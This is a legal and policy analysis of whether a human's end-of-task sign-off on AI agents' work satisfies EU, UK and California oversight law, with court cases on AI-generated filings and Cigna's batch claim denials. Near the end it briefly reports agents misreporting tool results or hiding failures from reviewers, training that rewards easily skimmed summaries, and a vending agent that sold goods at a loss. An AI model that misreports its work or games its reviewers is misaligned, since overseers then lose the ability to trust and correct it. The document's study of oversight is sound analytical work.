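The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The main change, to the contract exception, would have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would have made automated decisions easier to justify, but the proposal did not set a new test for when human involvement is meaningful.

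Member states resisted the change. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a European network of digital rights organisations, reports that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU appeared to drop the amendments to the structure of Article 22. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, announced its agreed position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It will next negotiate with the European Parliament, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The existing Article 22 remains in force in the meantime.

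### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK has put the test for human involvement into statute. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling.

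Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. The ICO describes the reform as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations*. A UK employer may let an agent reject applicants by itself if the employer tells them about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to some decisions, including those that use sensitive data such as health records.

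A superficial sign-off is therefore not automatically unlawful in the UK. It becomes a problem when an employer uses it to claim that a person made the decision, and so leaves out the safeguards.

The Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a person "to accept, reject or influence the decision". Giving an officer working buttons to approve or reject a decision could therefore count as human involvement, even if the officer barely looked at the case. Parliament used different words for everyone else, so "meaningful" involvement presumably requires more than the opportunity to press a button.

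The police may sometimes act before any person is involved. If the usual safeguards would obstruct an investigation, for example, a police force may omit them, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The Act accepts this later review in place of the safeguards, but it does not treat the original decision as a human one.

#### What the ICO expects from a reviewer

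The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, gives the most detailed account of what a reviewer must do. She should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
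- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer must meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unreviewed. Helping to design the system does not count either, because designers cannot influence a particular case that arises later. Someone who only enters the data is excluded for the same reason.

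When software only applies a rule that a person fixed in advance, it may not be making a decision of its own. The ICO gives the example of a shop that decides which payment cards to accept and has software apply that rule. An agent that weighs an applicant's experience against a job description does more than apply a fixed rule, so a person could not replace a review of the result by writing the agent's instructions.

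The ICO also expects a person to act before the organisation applies the decision to anyone, while she can still change it. This is important for agents because they can act during a task. Suppose a bank's agent investigates suspected fraud, freezes twelve accounts and gives an analyst a report to approve at the end of the day. She can unfreeze the accounts, but the twelve customers have already been unable to pay for things. A permission prompt before each freeze would let her decide in time, if she also saw the evidence.

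#### Hiring managers who approve scores

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, compared this standard with what employers do. Most employers believed that their tools only supported human decisions. They required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores on a dashboard and select people for the next stage. But the evidence indicated that managers often gave low-scoring candidates little or no attention, so the employers were in practice making solely automated decisions.

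In the ICO's case study, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score and can open every candidate's answers. But she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Those rejections are solely automated, although she clicked on each of them.

In a second example, which passes the test, a recruiter reviews all the scores and answers, consults other material such as CVs, and decides whether each candidate should progress. Like the manager, she receives the tool's ranking only when it is finished, but she differs in what she examines and in treating every candidate the same way.

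The result can vary within one batch of applications. In the earlier example, where ten of 400 applicants were shortlisted, a manager who studies only those ten may be meaningfully involved in selecting them, but the other 390 have received automated rejections.

The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and human resources professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. The ICO's own findings are about scoring tools. Agents that also search for information or hold interviews could leave a manager with even more to check. Checking the work of either system would be difficult for the same basic reason, which is that employers buy them to reduce the time staff spend on each applicant.

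The ICO's guidance is not yet final. Its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) report of 13 November still lists guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO also invited evidence about AI agents until 20 November, which will inform a statutory code (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The government can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that specify when human involvement is or is not meaningful.

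### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and drivers, even if they are self-employed. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Platforms' duties depend on those national laws, because a directive does not generally bind private companies directly.

Article 10(5) of the directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that causes equivalent harm. A platform cannot rely on the GDPR's exceptions for contracts and consent to automate these decisions. A food delivery company could have an agent collect complaints about a rider and recommend a suspension, but a person would have to make the decision.

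The provision does not state how much work that person must do. A platform might therefore argue that an employee who approves the agent's finished case file has taken the decision. The Amsterdam ruling against Uber suggests that a court may look for more than a symbolic act, although that case concerned the GDPR, not the directive.

Other parts of the directive make a perfunctory approval harder to defend. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The directive also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work. Without this protection, employees could have formal authority to reject an agent's recommendation but be too afraid of a reprimand to use it.

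Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their systems with workers' representatives at least every two years. If a platform removes a worker's access to an account, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can request a review, and the platform must give a substantiated written reply within two weeks. Meeting these duties does not remove the requirement that a human make the decision.

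### California's rules on automated decisions

California's rules under its consumer privacy law cover automated decision-making technology used for significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses that already use the technology for such decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. They will have to notify people beforehand. According to the National Law Review, they will also have to give people access to details of how the technology was used and, in certain contexts, let them opt out.

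The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses its output without human involvement. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) reproduces the definition of human involvement, which requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

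All three conditions must hold. A loan officer who understands an agent's report and has the authority to reject it still fails the second condition if she never opens the applicant's file. If she meets all three, the technology falls outside the definition, as Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* notes, and the business avoids the associated duties.

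The definition does not specify when the review must happen, so an officer could approve an agent's completed assessment as long as she analysed it before the bank used it to decide. She would not have to follow the agent's individual steps unless they were relevant to the decision. The definition also sets no minimum review time. A business could claim human involvement after a very short review, but it would have to explain how anyone could have analysed the material so quickly.

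A business cannot avoid the rules by calling its product an AI agent. The CPPA, California's privacy agency, rejected a commenter's concern that removing the term "artificial intelligence" from the rules would create such a loophole. It replied that the rules cover AI-based technology that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making.

### Medical necessity

California's SB 1120 sets a stricter standard for health insurers and health plans. Since 1 January 2025, it has prohibited them from using AI or other software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, must decide whether care is medically necessary.

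The law also requires the clinician to consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. In a dispute over spinal surgery, for example, the insurer would need a reviewer who has a medical licence, is competent to assess that surgery, and considers the particular patient's condition.

Under SB 1120, insurers may still use software to help with reviews. An agent could collect the records, compare them with the insurer's criteria and prepare a file for a clinician, who would then decide. The law therefore does not rule out review at the end of an agent's task. But a clinician who signs a list of proposed denials without considering the patients' histories has not made the determination that the law requires.

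An agent's summary is a harder case. It might give the relevant history accurately, and the law does not expressly require the clinician to open every original document. But if the summary omits a failed earlier treatment, the clinician may have no way to notice. An insurer that gives its reviewers only summaries would struggle to show that they considered each patient's circumstances.

The law isn't entirely clear on whether an agent may approve treatment automatically. It prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care, which suggests that automatic approvals are allowed. But the next sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, which could cover approvals too. Allowing automatic approvals fits the law's purpose better, since patients need protection mainly from refusals.

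### AI-generated text

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires deployers to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest was generated or manipulated by AI. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A news site could therefore omit the disclosure from an agent's report on a council budget if an editor reviewed the report and the publisher accepted editorial responsibility for it.

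The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission approved the content of guidelines on it in July, in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The guidelines take effect only when the Commission formally adopts them, after completing all the language versions.

Article 50(4) exempts a text only if a human has reviewed it and someone accepts responsibility for it, so an editor's check is not enough if the publisher refuses responsibility. The article does not define "human review" or require the reviewer to have any training. The reviewer and the responsible party can be different, whereas a lawyer who signs a document must stand behind it herself.

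End-of-task sign-off fits this rule better than the others. The editor can read the whole text before publication, and the text normally has no effect on the public until then. She cannot tell from the finished report whether the agent invented a quotation, so a careful review may require access to the sources. If she cannot do this, the publisher can label the text and publish it anyway. A company that wants to suspend a rider or refuse surgery has no comparable option.

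### How the rules compare

The table lists the legal tests, including regulators' interpretations of the GDPR and UK law. "Finished work" means work that an agent has completed but that has not yet affected the person concerned.

| Rule | Timing | Information | Competence | Authority to change the result | Can approval of finished work suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Before the decision takes effect | All relevant data | Enough to change the decision | Required | Yes, if the reviewer has real influence |
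| UK, Article 22A | Before the organisation applies the decision | The data and factors behind it | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Required | Yes, if someone reviews every person's case |
| Platform Work Directive | Before an account restriction or closure | No list for the initial decision | Competence and training | Required, with protection from reprisals | Possibly, if the person really takes the decision |
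| California's automated decision rules | No fixed point, but the analysis must inform the decision | The output and other relevant information | Ability to interpret and use the output | Required | Yes, if all three conditions hold |
| SB 1120 | Before a denial, delay or change of care | Provider's recommendation, medical history and individual circumstances | Licence and competence in the clinical issue | The clinician makes the determination | Only if the clinician considers the individual case |
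| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Before publication | Not specified in the article | Not specified in the article | Implicit in editorial control | Yes, if someone also holds editorial responsibility |

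## The view that a final sign-off can meet the law

Supporters of end-of-task sign-off argue that someone who can judge an agent's finished work, and refuse it, may provide the oversight a law requires without following every step. They do not argue that any click on "approve" is enough. Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at the Polish firm Wardyński & Partners, sets out much of the legal reasoning behind this view in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*. He writes about high-risk AI systems in general, so applying his reasoning to agents takes some interpretation. American courts' and bar associations' rules on what a lawyer's signature means also support the view.

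### The power to intervene

Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that human oversight, at its most basic, means that a person can intervene or overrule an algorithm's decision. On this view, oversight is a power that a person can hold without constantly using it.

Article 14 of the AI Act fits this view because it concerns what overseers are "enabled" to do. Wojdyło notes that providers must make oversight possible, but the Act does not expressly require them to build systems that refuse to run without it. He finds that the Act requires a human decision in only two cases. One is remote biometric identification, and the other is software that assesses whether someone is likely to commit a crime, which may only support a human assessment. Elsewhere he sees no general duty to put a human in the loop,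 although a particular system's risks may make one necessary.

He reads the requirement for a stop button in a similar way. Its aim may be to let people correct a faulty system for the future, which would not require the ability to interrupt every run. A manager who reviews a hiring agent's shortlists, and shuts the agent down when the shortlists become unreliable, might then satisfy this requirement without ever stopping the agent mid-task.

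Anthropic took a related position in a February 2026 study of how people use its agents. It argued that for oversight to be effective, people must be able to intervene when it matters but don't need to approve every action. Anthropic sells agents and was not interpreting Article 14. Its argument also concerns people who can step in while the agent is working. A developer who sees only the finished pull request can't do that, so the study supports occasional intervention more than sign-off alone.

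A very literal reading of the Act would go further and make oversight optional for deployers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that deployers have only minimal obligations to carry out oversight measures. Wojdyło rejects the literal reading. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures, and some deployers must also explain how they will carry out those measures. These duties would make little sense if a deployer could choose to have no overseer.

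### Less oversight for lower risks

Wojdyło reads "proportionate" in Article 14 as referring to how intensive the oversight is, and "appropriate" as referring to whether a measure suits the system. A low-risk system might need only periodic checks, while a highly autonomous one with serious effects could need constant monitoring.

If an agent's results can be reversed, Wojdyło thinks a deployer may review them after they take effect, and may review only some of them, such as decisions that the people affected have challenged. He also recommends testing a sample of results whether or not anyone has complained. For example, if an agent sets employees' annual pay rises, a manager could review the disputed rises and a sample of the others, then pay the difference to anyone who had received too little. On this reading, the Act does not require the manager to approve every rise in advance.

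He is much stricter about irreversible results. In his example, an AI system monitors several thousand students during an exam and can remove anyone it suspects of cheating. A student who is wrongly removed loses the chance to sit the exam. Wojdyło would therefore have a person learn of each proposed removal early enough to examine the case and stop it. This is still a sign-off, because the system may finish its analysis first, but the person has to give it separately for each student.

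Agents complicate this distinction because a single task can include both kinds of action. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the examples of emailing third parties, making payments and changing live databases. If a provider's risk assessment finds that such actions would leave an unacceptable risk because they cannot be undone, reviewing them afterwards cannot be enough. Proportionality therefore best supports a single sign-off when the agent waits for a person's approval before taking these actions.

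Wojdyło also warns providers against using the word "appropriate" as an excuse to leave out oversight that would slow their systems down. He thinks some systems may have to become less efficient for human oversight to be real.

### Judging the finished result

A finished result can be easier to judge than the technical steps that led to it. While repairing the discount-code fault, an agent might ask the developer to approve a file search and the installation of a software package. She can't tell from these requests whether the repair will work, but in the pull request she can see the changed function and the result of a test that applies the same discount code twice.

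Approving a plan has a similar weakness. Zhu and Cai note that people see different information at each point of oversight, and that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the exact values an agent later gives to a tool. The developer might approve a plan to "refund affected customers" with no way of knowing that the agent will refund one of them £400 instead of £40. She could catch that mistake by checking the finished list of refunds before the agent paid them.

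A company might also prefer one careful review to fifty hurried ones because, according to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), frequent or rushed requests for review can make reviews worse.

Under Wojdyło's definition of prior oversight, a person must act before the system's output has real effects, but she may need to see the output to understand what the system has done. A review at the end of an agent's work can therefore count as prior oversight.

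This argument depends on how much a reviewer can learn from the result, and a shortlist contains little about the rejected applicants. For delegated work, Zhu and Cai list a task record and a package of evidence alongside the signed result, because the finished work can leave out what a contractor did privately. A reviewer with those materials could check some rejections against the original applications, but she would then be judging more than the finished result.

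### A named person who answers for the work

Sign-off also gives courts and regulators a named person to hold responsible. The AI Act's exception for reviewed text likewise requires someone to hold editorial responsibility. Professions have long had similar arrangements. For example, a senior lawyer can sign a document that a junior colleague researched and wrote, and she answers for it as if it were her own.

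In US federal courts, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires at least one lawyer to sign every written motion in their own name, unless the party has no lawyer (Richmond, 2025, *Rule 11 Signature Requirement*). By presenting the motion to the court, the lawyer certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis and its factual claims have evidentiary support, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

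The signer does not have to write the motion but must make the inquiry. Justice Scalia (1989), in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group*, explained that a lawyer cannot leave this to "some trusted subordinate", because the signature represents that the lawyer "personally has applied his own judgment". A trial court had imposed a $100,000 sanction on a law firm because its lawyer had not sufficiently investigated a forgery claim. The Supreme Court held that only the individual signer could be sanctioned. A 1993 amendment made firms jointly responsible in most cases, but courts still quote Scalia on the signer's personal duty.

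Rule 11 supports the case for sign-off because it lets a person take responsibility at the end for work that others have done. But a lawyer who signs without checking breaks the rule, even if someone more experienced prepared the document.

#### How much a lawyer must check

The American Bar Association applied existing professional duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Under the opinion, which is advisory, lawyers must check what these tools produce, but how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. A tool designed for legal practice may need less independent verification, particularly if the lawyer's past experience gives good reason to rely on it.

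The ABA's position is a professional version of the argument from proportionality, and lawyers disagree about it. Mississippi's bar adopted the ABA's wording, which a commentator in the National Law Review calls simply wrong. The position makes sense for a task such as generating ideas, where a bad suggestion does little harm. It is riskier for citations, because a tool that was right fifty times can still produce a fake case the next time.

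The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is stricter and deals directly with agents. Lawyers must review all AI output for accuracy before submitting it to a court, and must not let an agent file documents by itself. The more autonomy a system has, the more oversight the lawyer must provide. Lawyers must still exercise independent judgment even when an agent can complete a task alone.

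California may make some of this binding. California Courts Newsroom's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the committee behind the guidance proposed changes to the state's professional rules, including a duty to verify every AI output. The proposed rules do not mention agentic AI, although the state's Supreme Court had asked the committee to address it. Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* criticises the omission.

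#### Two filings that the signers had not checked

In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, three lawyers signed a filing that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. One lawyer had drafted it and asked his firm's in-house AI tool to add case law. The other two had not read it and apparently never received a copy. The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming held in its *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025) that all three had violated Rule 11. The two who had not drafted the filing had relied on their colleague's experience, but the court said that making no inquiry at all could never be reasonable.

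The judge also thought the two lawyers could have noticed the problem without knowing AI was involved. The invented citations had no page references and gave only a year where the usual format requires a full date. This supports the claim that a finished document can be easy to check, at least for errors of this kind.

*Lifetime Well LLC v. ibspot.com Inc* (Kearney, 2026) involved a longer chain of delegation. A law clerk in New York used AI research tools to help prepare a motion with at least eight defective citations. Her supervisor had asked her to "double confirm" the citations but did not check them herself. A Pennsylvania lawyer, acting as local counsel, then signed the motion without reading the cases. Judge Kearney wrote that local counsel "is not a rubber stamp". He fined the supervisor $4,000 and ordered the local lawyer to send the decision to a professional association as a lesson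 for its members.

Both cases involved tools made for lawyers, which counts against relaxing checks just because a tool is specialised. In *Wadsworth*, however, the drafter was using AI this way for the first time, so he lacked the experience that the ABA's opinion refers to.

These decisions concern text produced with AI, and the signer could have checked every citation before filing. They apply fairly well to an agent that drafts a report for approval, but less well to one that rejects applicants or moves money during its task, because a reviewer may have no similar way to find a mistake or prevent its effects.

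### Responsibility without oversight

The main objection is that holding someone responsible afterwards does not show that anyone oversaw the work. In *Lifetime Well*, the two lawyers were responsible for the motion, but opposing counsel and the judge's staff found the errors. Kearney notes that such violations persist despite repeated warnings from judges, so the threat of sanctions has not made every signer check the work.

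A Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* shows even more clearly that signing a filing and taking responsibility for it is different from reviewing it. A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated professional rules over false AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility anyway, which may have helped him.

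The person who signs off on an AI system's work may also be blamed for failures she could not realistically have prevented. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a legal analysis by Fink that calls such an overseer a "liability sponge". A manager with two minutes to approve an agent's 60-page report could be in this position. Her signature would give the company someone to blame but would not make the report any safer.

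One reply is that people take more care before they sign if they are personally responsible. Scalia argued that sanctioning the individual signer creates this incentive directly. Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought that sanctions on the firm could also encourage it to monitor its lawyers. The signer's incentive is weaker under the AI Act because its fines for inadequate oversight fall on providers and deployers. An employee who approves an agent's work may face no penalty under the Act.

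A better reply is that Rule 11 requires the signer to investigate. Courts look at what she did before signing, so her signature means more than a click on a bare "approve" button. But it does not prove that she investigated, and sanctions depend on someone discovering that she didn't. An opponent and a judge scrutinise a court filing, whereas a job applicant whom an agent rejects may never learn that anything went wrong. The reported cases are failures, so they cannot show how often lawyers do check.

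### When supporters consider a sign-off enough

For irreversible results, Wojdyło requires a qualified person who understands the system, examines every case before it has effects and has enough time to refuse. Other software may give this person information, but it cannot replace their own awareness of what the system is doing. For reversible results, he would allow later and selective review, as long as people can correct any errors they find.

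Lawyers add conditions on what the agent may do before anyone signs. An agent with access to a firm's email could disclose a client's secrets while preparing an accurate motion. The State Bar of California therefore expects lawyers to restrict an agent's access to confidential information, and to have safeguards and human review in place before it sends any of it outside the firm. National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026) likewise argues that lawyers must control what an agent may do as well as check what it writes.

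Bar associations do not require prior approval for everything. In February 2026, Oregon's bar considered whether AI agents may interact autonomously with prospective clients and answered "Yes, qualified", according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). Among other conditions, lawyers must understand how the tools work and protect confidential information.

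The local lawyer's new practice in *Lifetime Well* shows what a proper sign-off can require. He and the New York firm agreed that he would receive every future filing, with all the authorities it cites, at least 48 hours before its deadline.

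## The view that a final sign-off is oversight in name only

Critics of end-of-task sign-off doubt that most people who approve automated work will have a fair chance to check it. A lawyer has that chance when a filing arrives 48 hours early with every cited authority attached. The critics also think a required signature can do harm, because it reassures regulators and the public while shifting blame away from those who chose the system.

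### What people cannot do

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 documents on public bodies' use of algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

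Green mainly objects that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. A ban on solely automated decisions gives an agency an incentive to add an official who approves everything, although courts have since refused to accept symbolic involvement as enough, as in the Uber ruling. Letting people depart from an algorithm's advice helps only if they can tell when the advice is wrong, and most of the research Green reviews suggests that they can't. For example, American judges often overrode risk scores, but typically to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended for release.

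He is no more hopeful about "meaningful" involvement. The policies suggest that a reviewer should have the authority to disagree, understand the system and consider all the relevant information. Judges already have the authority to disagree. Explanations of how a system works can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the results. The job itself is also a poor fit for an agency's staff, who must check the predictions of an algorithm that the agency adopted because it predicts better than they do.

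Green also objects that policies requiring oversight make flawed systems look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. The court worried that the tool might be inaccurate or biased, but a judge's discretion does not fix either problem.

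Green therefore disagrees with Hennis and others who want reviewers to overrule the system regularly. If a system is safe only when officials often override it, he thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it.

Green wrote before AI agents were widely used, and his evidence mostly concerns single predictions, such as risk scores and face matches. Some of an agent's work is easier to check than a risk score, because a developer can test a repaired discount function immediately, while a judge cannot know at sentencing whether the defendant will reoffend. His argument therefore applies more directly to an agent that ranks job applicants or borrowers than to one that writes code.

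### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human overseer can be blamed for an automated system's failure although she had little control over the system. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The moral crumple zone protects the technology at the person's expense.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. The press blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".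 But a pipe involved in the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on that aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot that hands over control with the specified warning time has worked correctly, so only the pilot can be at fault.

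The person closest to an accident is not always blamed for it. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press reports blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer's software before the accidents became widely known.

Someone who approves an agent's finished work may have even less control than the operators at Three Mile Island had, because she was not present while the agent was running. But blaming the approver is sometimes fair, as in *Wadsworth*, where citations went unchecked.

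Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and not about legal liability. But an employer can discipline the employee who signed even if that employee isn't legally liable. Green reports that Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

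### How using agents can weaken their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues apply this criticism to agents. They add that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the overseer may get worse at the job over time.

Part of the problem is that developers judge agent designs mainly by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat the reviewer's needs as a separate matter. An agent may also misreport what a tool returned or conceal a failure, so a reviewer who relies on its summary may be checking an inaccurate account. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone, and must also oversee the agent while it works.

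The other part is practice. In 1983, the researcher Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, although the operator must still take over when something unusual goes wrong. Two of the pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus aircraft. In the same way, a developer who lets an agent write all the payment code for a year may become slower to recognise a fault in it, and a newcomer who starts with the agent may never learn how.

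Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired reviewers tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If a company trains its agent on records of what people approved, the training rewards such summaries, which then encourage less careful review. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever a company treats approval as proof of good work.

The paper presents this loop as a risk and reports no observed case of it. Much of its evidence on declining skills comes from other uses of AI. For instance, it cites early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which does not show that recruiters become worse at reviewing shortlists. The argument also applies beyond end-of-task sign-off, since a person who watches an agent all day could lose the same skills.

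### Article 14 and agents that people cannot follow

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that Article 14(4) of the AI Act, which lists what overseers must be able to do, "naively" assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions.

An automatic kill switch needs a trigger that someone has specified in advance, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may go wrong in a way that nobody predicted. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and there is none once an agent has emailed a customer's medical records to a stranger.

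An experiment at Anthropic shows how an agent can fail without producing any single output that a reviewer could refuse. The company had Claude run a small office vending business for a month. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts when employees asked for them and once proposed to deliver products in person. The business lost money, and a manager approving the accounts at the end of the month could only have recorded the loss. Newer models and better oversight tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive, later improved the results considerably in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system gave away a PlayStation and lost over $1,000.

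The argument about kill switches applies less strongly to the "stop" button in Article 14, because a person can press it without having predicted the fault, as long as she notices it. The broader argument also counts against live monitoring. If nobody can follow an agent in real time, a careful review of the finished work may be the better of two imperfect checks. Even then, a provider breaches Article 14 if it sells a high-risk agent that nobody can monitor or stop.

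### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023, ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, based on an investigation with The Capitol Forum. Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the US, had a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for particular illnesses. If a claim didn't match the list, the software sent it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims.

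Former employees told ProPublica that Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one doctor said. Internal records showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months.

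Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these denials. A $350 blood test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D, but Cigna refused to pay for it, saying it was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the blood was drawn, an outside doctor reviewed his records and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. The second Cigna doctor had considered his case individually and still reached the wrong result, so more time for review might not have been enough unless the reviewer was also independent of the insurer.

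#### Cigna's answer

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings. It called the claim that its doctors reject requests without examining them "incorrect". It also said that PxDx reviews take place after treatment, so they affect who pays and do not prevent anyone from receiving care. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, Cigna added that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

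In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions, Cigna calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but does not offer another. It says its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

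Cigna's best argument is that its written coverage policy had already determined the outcome of these cases, so its doctors could rely on it and review them quickly. This may be true of many claims. But if the policy determines the outcome, the doctor's signature adds little, and a patient who was promised a doctor's judgment has not received it.

#### The lawsuit

Policyholders sued Cigna in California in July 2023, in the case now known as *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their main claim for benefits. According to Cigna's summary of the ruling, the plaintiffs could not point to anything in their health plans that required Cigna to pay these claims or prohibited a system like PxDx.

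The judge let some of the plaintiffs continue with two other claims. One alleges that Cigna breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, and the other alleges unfair competition under California law. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes this part of the ruling to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care.

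Three of the six plaintiffs were dropped from the case because they lacked standing, the legal right to bring these claims. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that insurers in such lawsuits sometimes deny that an algorithm handled a plaintiff's claim, and that this can be hard to disprove. A doctor's signature on the denial letter makes it harder. Van Terheyden knew nothing about PxDx when he received his denial letter.

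The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another plaintiff on 12 August 2026, leaving two. Twelve days later, the parties reported in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed that the plaintiffs file their case for a class action by 29 October. The court has set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut. The March 2025 ruling decided only which claims could proceed, so whether the doctors' review was adequate remains in dispute.

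PxDx matched codes against a list and was not an AI agent. An agent could write a plausible explanation for each denial, which might help a careful doctor or make a hurried one more willing to sign. But the doctor would face much the same pressure, because the insurer saves money only if each review is short.

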